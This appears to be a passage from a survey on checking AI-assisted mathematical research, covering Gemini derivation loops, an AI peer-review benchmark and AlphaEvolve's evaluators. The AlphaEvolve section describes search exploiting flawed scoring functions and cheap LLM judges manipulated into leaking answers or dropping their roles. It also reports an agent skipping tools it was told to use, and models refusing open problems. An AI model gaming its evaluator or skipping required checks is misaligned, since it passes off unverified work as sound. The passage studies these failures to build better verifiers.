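| 0 | Nobody has completely checked the reasoning | The result does not depend on any computation |
| 1 | The authors or their collaborators checked it | Ordinary calculations, simulations or plots support the claim |
| 2 | An expert from outside the project checked it | Exact arithmetic, guaranteed error bounds or a complete search prove a finite claim |
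| 3 | A proof assistant checked it | Someone else reproduced the computation, or a formal proof covers it |

Computer-assisted proofs usually reduce a theorem to a finite list of numerical facts and then establish those facts by machine. The proof needs both the reduction and the numerical facts to be right, so under this proposal a reader can trust the whole only as much as its weaker part, and a high N level cannot make up for a low A level.

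One of Tian and Narayanan's examples concerns the deletion channel, a connection that loses some bits without leaving any sign of where they were. Its capacity is the highest rate at which information can get through reliably. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used several AI agents to produce bounds that fix the capacity to within one hundredth of a bit. Exact and interval calculations support the numerical part, which Tian and Narayanan rate N-2. But Papailiopoulos wrote that he did not fully understand the proof, so they infer A-0. The calculations show that certain numbers satisfy certain inequalities, but not that those inequalities apply to the channel. The agents that reviewed one another's work do not count as outside experts. Another AI-assisted result about the same channel, an upper bound by O. Soysal, gets A-3 and N-3 because it has a Lean proof that covers both the argument and the computation.

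Tian and Narayanan's table has 24 entries. Seven have A-3, six have A-1, one lies between A-1 and A-2, and the deletion-channel bounds have A-0. For the other nine, the published descriptions don't show whether anyone completely checked the reasoning. Tian and Narayanan chose the cases as illustrations and relied on what the authors disclosed, so the table doesn't measure how common unchecked proofs are. It does show that readers often can't tell whether the reasoning was completely checked when a paper uses the common phrase "the authors take responsibility". *Survey of AI for Research v0*, a survey of automated research systems, makes the related point that a paper should claim no more than what the survey calls the "strongest verifier" can support.

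### What an ablation would have to measure

All this evidence comes from people describing their own tools. Zimmer and colleagues write that agents improved significantly once they had to verify claims at least numerically, but they give no figures. They developed their methods over about a year and a half, while the underlying models were changing, so comparing early and late sessions would mix the effect of the rules with the effect of better models. Koren says his comparison was not a controlled experiment. His three setups differed in the part of the problem they addressed and the kind of reward they used, as well as in how they checked the work.

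An ablation would remove all the rules, or one at a time, and keep everything else the same. Aggarwal and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training their conjecturing program without its Skeptical agent. *The Agentic Researcher* contains no such test of its rules. *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* (2026) describes a related system, AutoSciRub, which generates checkable criteria for each research task. Its abstract reports that these criteria improve research agents, but they differ from a fixed list of rules because they are made for a single task.

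To test the Berlin rules, an experimenter would need a set of claims known to be true or false. Some false claims should fail at n = 2 and others only in large or unusual cases, because a script that tries small numbers easily catches the first kind. The set also needs true claims, since an agent could avoid reporting falsehoods by rejecting everything. The same model would work on each claim with the same tools and budget, under the full rules, with one rule removed, and with no rules. In a fourth condition, it should get an equally long file of unrelated advice, in case any long list of instructions makes an agent work more carefully.

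The main outcome would be the share of false claims that the agent grades as verified in its final report. The experimenter would also need to record how many true claims the agent rejected, how many tasks it finished and what the work cost. If the rules cut that share of false claims from 20% to 10%, a study would need about 200 false claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many claims came from the same session, because one misunderstanding can affect all of them.

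The logs would show whether the agent ran the tests it reported. A written rule is only part of a prompt, and an agent can ignore it. The coding agents in the Berlin setup can also trigger automatic checks whenever a file changes, so another group could work with a program that blocks the grade "verified" until a test script has run and passed. If that group did much better than the group with the written rule, it would probably be because agents often skip checks they aren't forced to run.

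## Gemini derivations checked by running code and symbolic algebra

A program can also run the tests, so that the model doesn't decide whether they happen. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which Google's Gemini model has to supply code with every formula it proposes. An evaluation program runs the code and compares the result with a direct calculation. The loop solved a physics problem. In most of the paper's other case studies, which come mainly from theoretical computer science, researchers talked with the model and checked its answers themselves.

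### An integral for cosmic strings

Cosmic strings are hypothetical, extremely thin defects that may have formed in the early universe. A loop of string would emit gravitational waves at whole-number multiples N of a basic frequency, and physicists want to know the power at each N. For one well-studied family of loops, this depends on an integral over all directions r in space:

I(N, α) = ∫ f(r·a) f(r·b) dΩ, where f(t) = [1 − (−1)^N cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²).

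Here a and b are two directions that describe the loop, α is the angle between them, and r·a is the cosine of the angle between r and a. At t = 1 and t = −1 the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero, and for large N the function oscillates rapidly, so direct numerical integration becomes slow and unstable. The physicist Robert Scherrer set out the problem in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). That attempt produced only partial results, according to Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, which describes the Gemini loop in more detail:

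1. Propose. Gemini writes an intermediate expression in mathematical notation.
2. Code. It also writes a Python function that evaluates the expression.
3. Compare. The evaluation program runs the function at random parameter values and compares the results with a high-precision numerical calculation of the integral.
4. Report the error. If the code crashes, diverges or gives a wrong number, the program adds the error message and the size of the discrepancy to the model's next prompt.
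5. Revise or abandon. A search algorithm chooses which branch to extend next, dividing its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has hardly tried.

The search covered about 600 candidates, and the evaluation program rejected more than 80% of them. The methods section gives no tolerance for the comparison and leaves the details of the evaluation program to an appendix. Whenever the loop found a valid method, the researchers told the model not to reuse it, and they collected six methods this way.

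Some of the rejected candidates were correct. Three of the six methods write f as a sum of powers of t, which is mathematically correct but requires adding and subtracting terms as large as about 10²⁶ at N = 20. A program using the usual sixteen digits can then make rounding errors of around 10¹⁰, far larger than the answer. Brenner and colleagues report that all six methods agree for N up to about 15, but that one of these three fails completely at N = 20. A numerical check at large N would therefore reject a correct formula, and the 80% includes candidates that failed because of numerical instability as well as algebraic errors.

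### A missing factor that the loop let through

The best methods write f as a sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials P₀, P₂, P₄ and so on, with coefficients c₀, c₂, c₄ and so on. The integral is then

I(N, α) = 4π Σ c₂ⱼ² P₂ⱼ(cos α) / (4j + 1), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, ...

so the remaining task is to find the coefficients. The search produced a formula for them that was itself an infinite sum. One of the researchers then started a new session by hand with a larger version of the model, and asked it to verify the proofs and look for simplifications. It found that another of the six methods had missed a factor of 4j + 1. After correcting this, it compared the two methods and turned the infinite sum for each coefficient into a finite one.

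Anyone can test the final formula for N = 1. It gives c₀ = 1.2188 and

c₂ = 5(c₀ − 3/2) = −1.4059,

where the 5 is 4j + 1 for j = 1. Computed directly, c₀ is the integral of f from 0 to 1, and c₂ is five times the integral of f·P₂ over the same range, with P₂(t) = (3t² − 1)/2. Five points are enough for a good estimate:

| t | f(t) | f(t)·P₂(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 1.8209 | −0.7397 |
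| 0.5 | 1.3333 | −0.1667 |
| 0.75 | 0.6695 | 0.2301 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Simpson's rule multiplies the five values in a column by 1, 4, 2, 4 and 1, adds them up and divides by 12. This gives 1.2190 for c₀ and 5 × (−0.2810) = −1.4049 for c₂, close to the formula's values. Without the factor of 5, the formula would give −0.2812 for c₂, and this small test would expose the error.

The account of the correction doesn't explain how a program that compared every candidate with numerical values failed to catch such an error. The Python function may have been right and the written formula wrong. The loop ran only the code, so it would not have detected a mistake in the mathematical notation, much as Lean's kernel cannot detect a misformalization.

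Brenner and colleagues call the last step a handoff between a person and the AI, although their abstract describes the solution as autonomous. People also chose the problem, wrote the prompts and ruled out methods the model had already used. The final formula agrees closely with direct integration for a range of N and α, but the general result depends on the derivation, which is short enough for a physicist to check line by line.

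### A conjecture that fails for three items

Another case study, which needed no search program, concerns items that arrive one at a time in random order. Each item must go immediately to one of several agents, and the goal is to maximize the total value. The agents' values are submodular, meaning that an item never adds more value to a collection than to any subset of it. The greedy rule gives each item to the agent for whom it adds the most value.

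Korula and colleagues proved in 2015 that the greedy rule achieves at least 50.52% of the best possible total on average. They also proposed a conjecture that would raise this to 56.7%. It compares two ways of changing an order of the items: moving one item to the end, or leaving it in place and adding a copy of it at the end. Each change is scored by the value the last item adds, summed over every choice of item and averaged over all orders. They conjectured that copying never gives a higher average than moving.

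Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Vahab Mirrokni gave Gemini the 2015 paper and asked it to identify and solve an open question. In a single response, the model chose this conjecture and refuted it with three items and two agents. With the items renamed a, b and c, the values are:

| Items held | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10.1 | 10 |
| b | 10.1 | 7 |
| c | 10.1 | 11 |
| a and b | 15.2 | 17 |
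| a and c | 20.2 | 16 |
| b and c | 20.2 | 16 |
| a, b and c | 25.3 | 21 |

A verifier first has to confirm that these values are submodular. For agent 2, item a adds 10 on its own, 10 after b, 5 after c and 5 after both, so its contribution never rises as the collection grows. The other items pass the same test for both agents. Agent 1's values include an extra 0.1 per item, which prevents ties.

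Suppose the items arrive in the order a, b, c. Item a goes to agent 1 (10.1 against 10), b to agent 2 (7 against 5.1) and c to agent 1 (10.1 against 9). The last item therefore adds 10.1. A copy is worth nothing to an agent who already has the item, so it goes to the other agent. A copy of a adds 10 for agent 2, a copy of b adds 5.1 for agent 1, and a copy of c adds 9 for agent 2, which makes 24.1. The six possible orders give:

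| Order | Agent 1 receives | Agent 2 receives | Value added by the last item | Value added by the three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a, c | b | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| a, c, b | a, b | c | 5.1 | 20.1 |
| b, a, c | b, c | a | 10.1 | 18.1 |
| b, c, a | a, b | c | 5.1 | 20.1 |
| c, a, b | a, b | c | 5.1 | 20.1 |
| c, b, a | a, b | c | 5.1 | 20.1 |
| Total | | | 40.6 | 122.6 |

Moving an item to the end of a random order produces another random order. The average for moving is therefore three times the average value of the last item, or 3 × 40.6/6 = 20.3. The average for copying is 122.6/6, or about 20.43. Copying gives more, so the conjecture is false.

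The researchers checked the arithmetic themselves, and a reader can repeat the check in a few minutes. The counterexample rules out one way of proving the 56.7% figure, but the greedy rule may still achieve it.

### A corollary that assumed an open problem

Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist at the Illinois Institute of Technology, had a theorem he had never written up. He asked Gemini 3 Pro to write the paper, which took eight prompts. The theorem concerns a class of problems called S₂^P. In such a problem, a table of zeros and ones, too large to write out, is guaranteed to have either a row of all ones or a column of all zeros. It cannot have both, because the row and the column would cross. The decision problem is to say which exists, and the search problem is to find it.

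Jin-Yi Cai had already proved that a randomized algorithm can solve the decision problem if it has an NP oracle, a hypothetical helper that instantly answers questions such as whether a row contains a zero. Fortnow's theorem is that the search problem is equivalent to a class of search problems, TFNP^NP, in which a solution always exists and one can check it with the same oracle. Gemini found a proof without help, which surprised Fortnow.

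The mistake was in a corollary about the class Σ₂^P ∩ Π₂^P, which contains S₂^P. According to the corollary, if any method for the decision problem could be turned into a method for the search problem, then algorithms like Cai's could solve everything in this larger class. Gemini's proof assumed that the larger class lies inside S₂^P, which is an open question. Fortnow pointed this out in one prompt. The model then used the fact that problems in the larger class reduce to TFNP^NP, which is enough to prove the corollary.

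Running code would not have caught this error, because the assumption covers infinitely many problems with inputs of every size and has no known counterexample. Writing the proof in Lean would have exposed it, because the author would have had to enter the assumption as an extra axiom or a `sorry`. An easier check is to ask the model to list every outside result the proof uses and then look each one up. Woodruff and colleagues recommend this in general, and here the search would have led to an open problem instead of a theorem.

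Another quick test is to check whether the proof still works without the corollary's hypothesis. If the larger class were inside S₂^P, Cai's result would apply to it directly, and the hypothesis about turning decision into search would be unnecessary. When a proof works without one of its hypotheses, either it proves more than the author claimed or one of its steps is unjustified.

### How the model fails

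Woodruff and colleagues describe three recurring problems. The first is confirmation bias. When asked to prove a false conjecture, the model often fills the gaps with confident but vague arguments, so they recommend asking it to "prove or refute" a claim. The second is technical error, such as a reversed inequality, a dropped condition or a misapplied theorem. The third is that the model sometimes refuses to work on a problem because it recognizes the problem as open. Giving it only the definitions and the statement, without the paper, usually solves this.

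In a case study from graph theory, Gemini made several technical errors. It gave the value of one expression as about 0.31966 when it is about 0.13933, and it wrote an approximation that was meaningless because it treated a constant as a shrinking quantity. A script would have caught the first error. But Gemini also found that a construction in the researchers' earlier paper proved more than they had used it for. Benjamin Przybocki and Bernardo Subercaseaux built a correct proof on that observation, which would have been lost if a loop had discarded every attempt containing a wrong number.

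Researchers working on networks of classifiers believed their theorem and proof were correct, but asked Gemini to look for errors anyway. It found one they had missed, in a comparison between two sets of parameters that did not cover the same features. They then changed the assumptions and proved the theorem a different way.

In another case, a model reviewed a cryptography paper that claimed a major advance in very short proofs that a computation is correct. The paper's definition required two digests to match for every choice of random numbers, but its construction guaranteed a match only with high probability. Random tests would nearly always pass because the bad choices are rare, but an attacker could search for them. Two outside experts, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, confirmed that the gap was fatal to the main theorem. They also noted that the model had raised other, less relevant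 objections.

These are examples of successful collaboration. Unlike the tests on integer-sequence conjectures and Erdős problems, they don't come from a fixed list of problems, so they don't provide a success rate.

### Testing equations in a finished paper

The cosmic-string loop had an integral to compare each formula with. Most equations in a research paper have no such reference value, and a program can test only whether they are consistent with each other. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, built an automatic reviewer, Skepthical, with a mathematics module that works in five stages:

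| Stage | What happens | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A model copies out each central equation with its source text and a plan for testing it, and gives a reason for every numbered equation it leaves out | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Cross-check | A model from another company checks that the test code matches the equation in the paper, and separately audits equations that the paper states without deriving them | Claude Opus 4.7 |
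| Mechanical test | Software tests equalities and limits by exact algebra and at ten random points, and checks the units where they matter | Wolfram Engine and Pint |
| Verdict | A model combines the previous two results into pass, fail or uncertain | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Report | A model compiles the verdicts into an audit | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The cross-check guards against mismatches between the code and the written formula, which may have occurred in the cosmic-string work. The separate audit checks the stated equations because a derivation can be valid at every step and still start from a false equation.

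One of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues inserted into a real paper to test reviewers shows how this happens. In special relativity, the Lorentz factor γ describes how much a moving clock slows down. If v is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the correct formula is γ² = 1/(1 − v²). The altered paper had a square root in the denominator. Suppose an author starts from the altered formula and solves for v:

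1. γ² = 1/√(1 − v²)
2. √(1 − v²) = 1/γ²
3. 1 − v² = 1/γ⁴
4. v = √(1 − 1/γ⁴)

Line 4 is false because line 1 gives the wrong value of γ². At v = 0.6, line 1 gives γ² = 1/0.8 = 1.25, but the true value is 1/0.64 = 1.5625. Checking the algebra doesn't catch this error, because every step from line 1 to line 4 is correct for speeds from 0 up to the speed of light. A numerical check of the steps also passes, since putting 1.25 into line 4 gives 0.6 again. A check of units finds nothing because all the quantities are pure numbers.

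A verifier can find the error only by comparing line 1 with something outside the derivation. The module relies on Claude's recall of the standard formula. A model that had learned the wrong version, or that overlooked the square root, would accept line 1.

A more independent check is to compare the formula with a known special case. At low speeds, the kinetic energy mc²(γ − 1) must agree with Newton's ½mv², with v here in ordinary units. The correct formula gives this result, but the altered one gives half of it. This check works only if someone knows which special case to use, and a new formula may not have one.

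### Detection rates and false alarms

To measure how well reviewers find errors, Zubeldia and colleagues took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They made four versions of each, one clean and three with errors inserted by a language model. Each altered version contained four errors of varying severity: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one more general error. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors.

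A mathematical error could be a reversed sign, a missing term or mismatched units. Three language models from different companies decided by majority vote whether a review had found each error.

| Reviewer | Mathematical errors found, astrophysics | Mathematical errors found, machine learning | False share of all objections to clean papers, astrophysics | The same, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
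| Skepthical | 73.8% | 77.8% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 75.6% | 91.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, short checklist | 90.5% | 91.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| Claude Code, full instructions | 71.4% | 71.1% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 32.5% | 40.0% | 1.0% | 5.9% |

The detection rates are uncertain by roughly 10 to 17 percentage points either way because they are based on only 42 mathematical errors in astrophysics and 45 in machine learning. Even so, they give little reason to think computer algebra explains Skepthical's score, since GPT-5.5 did at least as well without tools. The short checklist, which only names the kinds of error to look for, raised GPT-5.5's detection rate in astrophysics but also produced far more false alarms.

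Skepthical's astrophysics reviews support the same conclusion. The reviews included 31 of the 42 mathematical errors, but only seven of these were in the mathematics module's report. Most of the others came from models that read the whole paper without running any algebra. Claude made this attribution in a single pass, so the split is approximate. Zubeldia and colleagues argue that mechanical checks still have an advantage because a reader can inspect and repeat them, whereas a single model's judgment of an equation is opaque.

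The benchmark also gives some evidence that written instructions are not always enough to make an agent run its checks. Claude Code had Skepthical's full instructions, access to the Wolfram software and permission to download papers. In the astrophysics runs it wrote Python scripts but never used the Wolfram software or retrieved a cited paper. Skepthical's program retrieves cited papers automatically, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while Claude Code found 26.7%. In machine learning the rates were 53.3% and 60.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zubeldia and colleagues think Skepthical had no advantage there because the models already know the machine learning literature well. Skepthical also uses models from three companies, so automatic retrieval may not account for the whole gap in astrophysics.

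Mathematical objections were the least reliable kind in the benchmark. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. But Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical objections. If it wrongly accepts an equation, another reviewer's correct objection to that equation counts as a false alarm. This could make the other systems look worse than they are and hide Skepthical's own mistakes.

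One of the researchers checked the detection verdicts for a single astrophysics paper by hand and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. In the other five cases, the panel had credited a reviewer with finding an error and the researcher had not. Nobody made a similar check of the false alarms.

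## AlphaEvolve and the scoring functions it exploited

A search that tries to get the highest possible score from a verifier will also find the verifier's errors. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a well-documented example. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried it on 67 problems. Most of them ask for an object that makes some number as large or as small as possible, such as the smallest cube that can hold eleven unit cubes. The system repeats three steps:

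1. Propose. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
2. Score. A fixed program, the evaluator, runs each new version and rates the object it builds.
3. Select. The highest-scoring programs go back to the language model.

In the usual setup, each evolved program is a search method. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one call to the language model can lead to millions of tested objects.

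Mathematicians usually write the evaluator, which both verifies AlphaEvolve's results and produces the score it optimizes. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, so a rule like the Berlin group's ban on changing an evaluation would not help. AutoGraphForge also uses a number, the margin, to guide its searches, but a graph with a correctly computed positive margin is a counterexample. Many of AlphaEvolve's scores only approximate the property the mathematicians want, so an object can score well because the approximation is poor for it.

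### A condition tested only at certain points

Georgiev and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's exploitation of scoring functions the "cheating phenomenon", although it requires no intent, since selection keeps whatever scores well. They attribute it to evaluators that test a condition, such as positivity, only at discrete points when it must hold everywhere, and to evaluators that rely on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

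Suppose an evaluator has to check that a function is positive from 0 to 1, and it computes the function only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = cos²(10πx) − 0.5

equals 0.5 at all eleven points, so it passes. Halfway between them it equals −0.5.

Such a test can prove that a function f is positive only if there is a limit on how fast f changes. Let L be the steepest possible slope and h the distance between neighbouring grid points. Every x is within h/2 of a grid point, so f(x) is at most Lh/2 below the value at that point. If the smallest grid value exceeds Lh/2, f is positive everywhere. Here L is 10π, or about 31.4, and Lh/2 is about 1.57. The smallest grid value is 0.5, so the test does not prove that f is positive.

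A finer grid can certify a function that really is positive. For example, cos²(10πx) + 0.1 has the same steepest slope and a minimum of 0.1. A grid of 158 equal steps is enough to certify it, because Lh/2 is then about 0.0994, which is below that minimum.

Someone choosing functions without looking at the grid would rarely pick one like f, but optimization makes such functions likely. Suppose that, among functions that pass the eleven-point test, a lower average earns a better score. A positive function can't have a negative average, but cos²(10πx) − 0.9 equals 0.1 at every grid point and averages −0.4. It therefore beats every valid solution, and selection will keep a function of this shape once the search finds one.

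The 3/N rule does not apply to tests that the search has optimized against, because it requires test points that are independent of the candidate. Random points drawn after the search meet this requirement. The function f is negative on half of the interval, so the probability that twenty such points all miss the negative half is about one in a million. In a problem about polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1, Georgiev and colleagues similarly used a coarse set of points during the search and a finer one afterwards. A narrow enough dip could still fall between the finer points.

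### Scores better than the best possible

In one problem, a score better than the proven optimum exposed the evaluator's error. The problem asks how few triangles a large graph can have when edges join a given share ρ of all pairs of vertices. Alexander Razborov had already proved the exact minimum for every ρ. If the vertices form two equal groups and edges join every pair from different groups, ρ is 1/2 and there are no triangles. With three equal groups, ρ is 2/3 and 2/9 of all triples of vertices are triangles.

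AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, and the evaluator plotted each one as a point by its shares of edges and triangles. The evaluator then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimize. The area soon fell below the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for real graphs.

The mistake was joining the points with straight lines. Between ρ = 1/2 and ρ = 2/3 the true curve bulges upwards, so a straight line between its endpoints runs below it. At the midpoint, ρ = 7/12, the line is at 0.111, while the true minimum is 0.119. The search had placed its points where the lines cut off as much of the curve as possible.

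The repaired score uses only the bounds that each graph implies for other values of ρ. Deleting edges never creates triangles, so a graph with triangle share t shows that the minimum is at most t for every smaller ρ. Adding an edge to a graph with n vertices creates at most n − 2 triangles, so the triangle share rises at most three times as fast as the edge share. The new evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area below all of these lines. At ρ = 7/12, the two graphs described above now give an upper bound of 0.222. This is far above the true minimum of 0.119, but adding more graphs lowers the bound, and the score can no longer beat the true optimum. With this evaluator, the search converged to Razborov's curve.

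The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried had also produced impossible scores. It concerns how much a function overlaps with copies of itself shifted by any distance from 0 to 1. The score was the smallest overlap divided by the square of the total area under the function, a ratio that earlier work had shown cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function for which these estimates were inaccurate. This can happen with cos²(10πx), which averages 1 when sampled only at multiples of 0.1 but has a true average of 1/2.

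Georgiev and colleagues write that, if they tried this problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions that are constant on intervals of a fixed width. Each integral would then become a finite sum. If a whole number of these intervals fits between 0 and 1, the evaluator would also need to check only finitely many shifts, because the overlap changes linearly between multiples of the width and so must be smallest at one of them. They did not return to the problem, but step functions improved the known bounds in closely related ones.

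A scoring function's numerical tolerance can also be exploited. Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices equidistant from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equidistant from it. In *math discovery at scale*, a 2025 blog post about the project, Tao recalls that the first evaluator for this problem accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Four vertices that almost coincide pass such a test because their distances to any other point are almost the same.

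The final score scales the polygon so that its largest distance is 1 before dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. If the four vertices are a small distance s apart, the error is usually about s and the quotient about 1/s, so moving them closer makes the score worse. With this repair, the search found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew existed, but it found none in which every vertex has four.

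### Verdicts from cheap language models

In two experiments, the evaluator called language models. One was a guessing game in which an evolved program had to identify a hidden function. The program could buy values of the function and ask simple questions of a model that had the formula and instructions not to reveal it. Evaluating one program took hundreds of calls, so the researchers used a very cheap model. The search found phrasings that made the model include the formula in its answer. The researchers then accepted only "yes" or "no" and counted anything else as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model still gave many wrong answers, especially about complicated functions.

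The other experiment used a logic puzzle with three guards in front of three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind door A. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Three cheap models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

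AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. It scored only $83, because the models playing the guards couldn't reliably answer questions such as whether they would say "yes" if asked something else. Clearer wording raised the score to $94. Later versions told the models to drop their roles and answer truthfully, and one of these scored the full $110. The evaluator thus gave a correct strategy too low a score and a perfect score to one that would fail with guards who follow the rules.

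A short program that applied the three rules to questions in logical notation would have closed this loophole, but it could not have read the English questions that the experiment was meant to include.

### Exact and interval arithmetic

Many loopholes come from rounding. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a program would report that the point (0.1, 0.3) is not on the line y = x + 0.2. An evaluator that allows a tolerance avoids this error but also accepts points that are only close to the line. Exact arithmetic with whole numbers or fractions needs no tolerance. For a problem about points and lines, Georgiev and colleagues therefore restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to fractional slopes and intercepts. This restriction excludes some arrangements of points and lines, because they cannot occur with whole-number coordinates.

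Exact arithmetic is also slower. In a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the evaluator had to find a function's last sign change. The researchers tried a fast floating-point version, which they call leaky, and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions.

Interval arithmetic covers the gaps between grid points, which fractions alone cannot do. It evaluates a function on a whole interval at once and returns a range guaranteed to contain every value. For x between 0.04 and 0.06, cos(10πx) lies between about −0.31 and 0.31, so its square is between 0 and 0.096. The function f from the grid example is therefore below −0.4 on that whole interval, which refutes the claim that f is positive. For cos²(10πx) + 0.1, a single evaluation on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a range of 0.1 to 1.1, which proves that the function is positive there. The slope method needed 158 steps.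 The software rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so rounding cannot exclude a true value.

The ranges that interval arithmetic returns can be too wide to prove a true claim. For example, x² − x + 0.3 is never below 0.05. On the interval from 0 to 1, x² lies between 0 and 1 and −x lies between −1 and 0. Interval arithmetic treats these two ranges as independent and returns −0.7 to 1.3, which doesn't show that the expression is always positive. Splitting the interval into 25 equal parts makes every lower bound at least 0.01, which proves that the expression is positive on the whole interval. An interval check without bugs can't certify a false claim, though it can leave a true one undecided.

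Some of AlphaEvolve's results still need a rigorous check. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a certain degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. AlphaEvolve found several apparent designs whose sizes improve on the published records, and the researchers accepted each one when its total error was below 10⁻⁸. An error that small does not prove that an exact design exists nearby. The researchers suggest proving this with Arb, a library for interval arithmetic, but leave it to future work.

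### A perfect score on a weak test set

Exact arithmetic does not help if the test cases are too easy. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes about eleven AlphaEvolve runs on a problem in algebraic geometry. A singularity is a point where a curve or surface is not smooth, and a blow-up is a substitution that can remove it. For example, the curve y² = x² + x³ has a singularity at (0, 0), where it crosses itself. Substituting y = xt gives x²(t² − 1 − x) = 0. The new curve t² = 1 + x is smooth and meets the line x = 0 at two points, t = 1 and t = −1, one for each branch of the crossing.

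Harder singularities need many blow-ups, and a proof must show that the process ends. Mathematicians do this with a ranking function, which assigns each singularity a value that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Such functions exist for equations over ordinary numbers. In positive characteristic, where adding p copies of 1 gives 0, nobody has found a general one, and the problem is open from dimension four upwards. For a simplified process with p = 3, Bérczi looked for a delayed ranking function, whose value may stay level or rise but must fall within a limited number of steps.

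In the first few runs, some programs relied on signals that change with time, such as the number of blow-ups so far. A function that returns the negative of that number falls at every step, whatever happens to the singularity. Bérczi restricted the programs to numerical features of the current singularity and required identical inputs to give identical outputs. The second requirement would not be enough alone, because a program that reads a step counter from its input would still meet it.

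Other perfect scores came from a weak test set or an error in the scoring. Bérczi found these problems by logging violations and plotting how the values changed, and added harder singularities whenever a function passed too easily. One function then had no violations on 71 singularities. Its values were discrete, which matters because a continuous value can keep falling by smaller and smaller amounts without the process ever ending. This function suggested a more general conjecture, but Bérczi found a counterexample, added the failing cases to the test set and expanded it to 100 singularities. A new search produced a function with no violations on any of them.

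That function survived the tests, and Bérczi presents the general statements it suggests as conjectures. The evaluator was also not fully independent of the programs it scored, because language models, including the Gemini 3 model built into AlphaEvolve's interface, wrote much of the code for both. Bérczi repeatedly checked and edited that code, and says most of the work went into the test set, the features and the scoring rules.

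### Patterns that hold on the test cases

Bérczi's *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) applies the same approach to three open conjectures, with about ten runs for each. One concerns Latin squares, n × n grids in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and column. A row or column is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to put its symbols in order. A square is odd if it has an odd number of odd rows and columns in total, and even otherwise. Noga Alon and Michael Tarsi conjectured that, when n is even, the numbers of odd and even squares are different.

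When n is odd, there are equal numbers of even and odd squares. Swapping the first two rows changes the parity of all n columns and leaves the total for the rows unchanged. Since n is odd, this changes the parity of the square, so the swap pairs every even square with an odd one. When n is even, the same swap leaves the square's parity unchanged. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to look for a more complicated rule that pairs most even squares with odd ones and leaves a small remainder with more squares of one parity than the other.

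The evaluator accepted a rule only if applying it twice returned every test square to its original form. It then rewarded changes of parity. Across the three problems, it usually relabeled each test case at random several times and counted the worst result, or one close to it, so that an arbitrary choice of labels couldn't raise a program's score.

Even if a rule passes all these tests, it still has to be proved that the rule works for every Latin square of every even size and that the squares it leaves unpaired do not cancel out. There are more than 10²⁰ Latin squares of size 8 alone, so the tests cover a tiny share of them. Bérczi claims no proofs and offers the results as explicit algorithms and conjectures for others to study.

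One of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments shows how a pattern can fail outside its test cases. The task was to place as few rectangles as possible on an n × n grid so that exactly one cell in each row and column stays uncovered. The evaluator tested programs only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as n = 36, for which the best answer is 45 rectangles. AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for all perfect squares, but when the researchers tested one on every n, it gave inconsistent results for values that aren't perfect squares.

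In another experiment, the researchers did turn a pattern into a proof. A finite version of three-dimensional space has p³ points, where p is a prime, and a Kakeya set in it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found small Kakeya sets for all primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, its set has 53 of the 125 points. Gemini Deep Think, a model for mathematical reasoning, derived a formula for the size and a proof. The researchers compared the formula with computed sizes for several primes, and AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the researchers had no exact formula to compare with, and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so people had to check it by hand.

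### The gains and the work of checking

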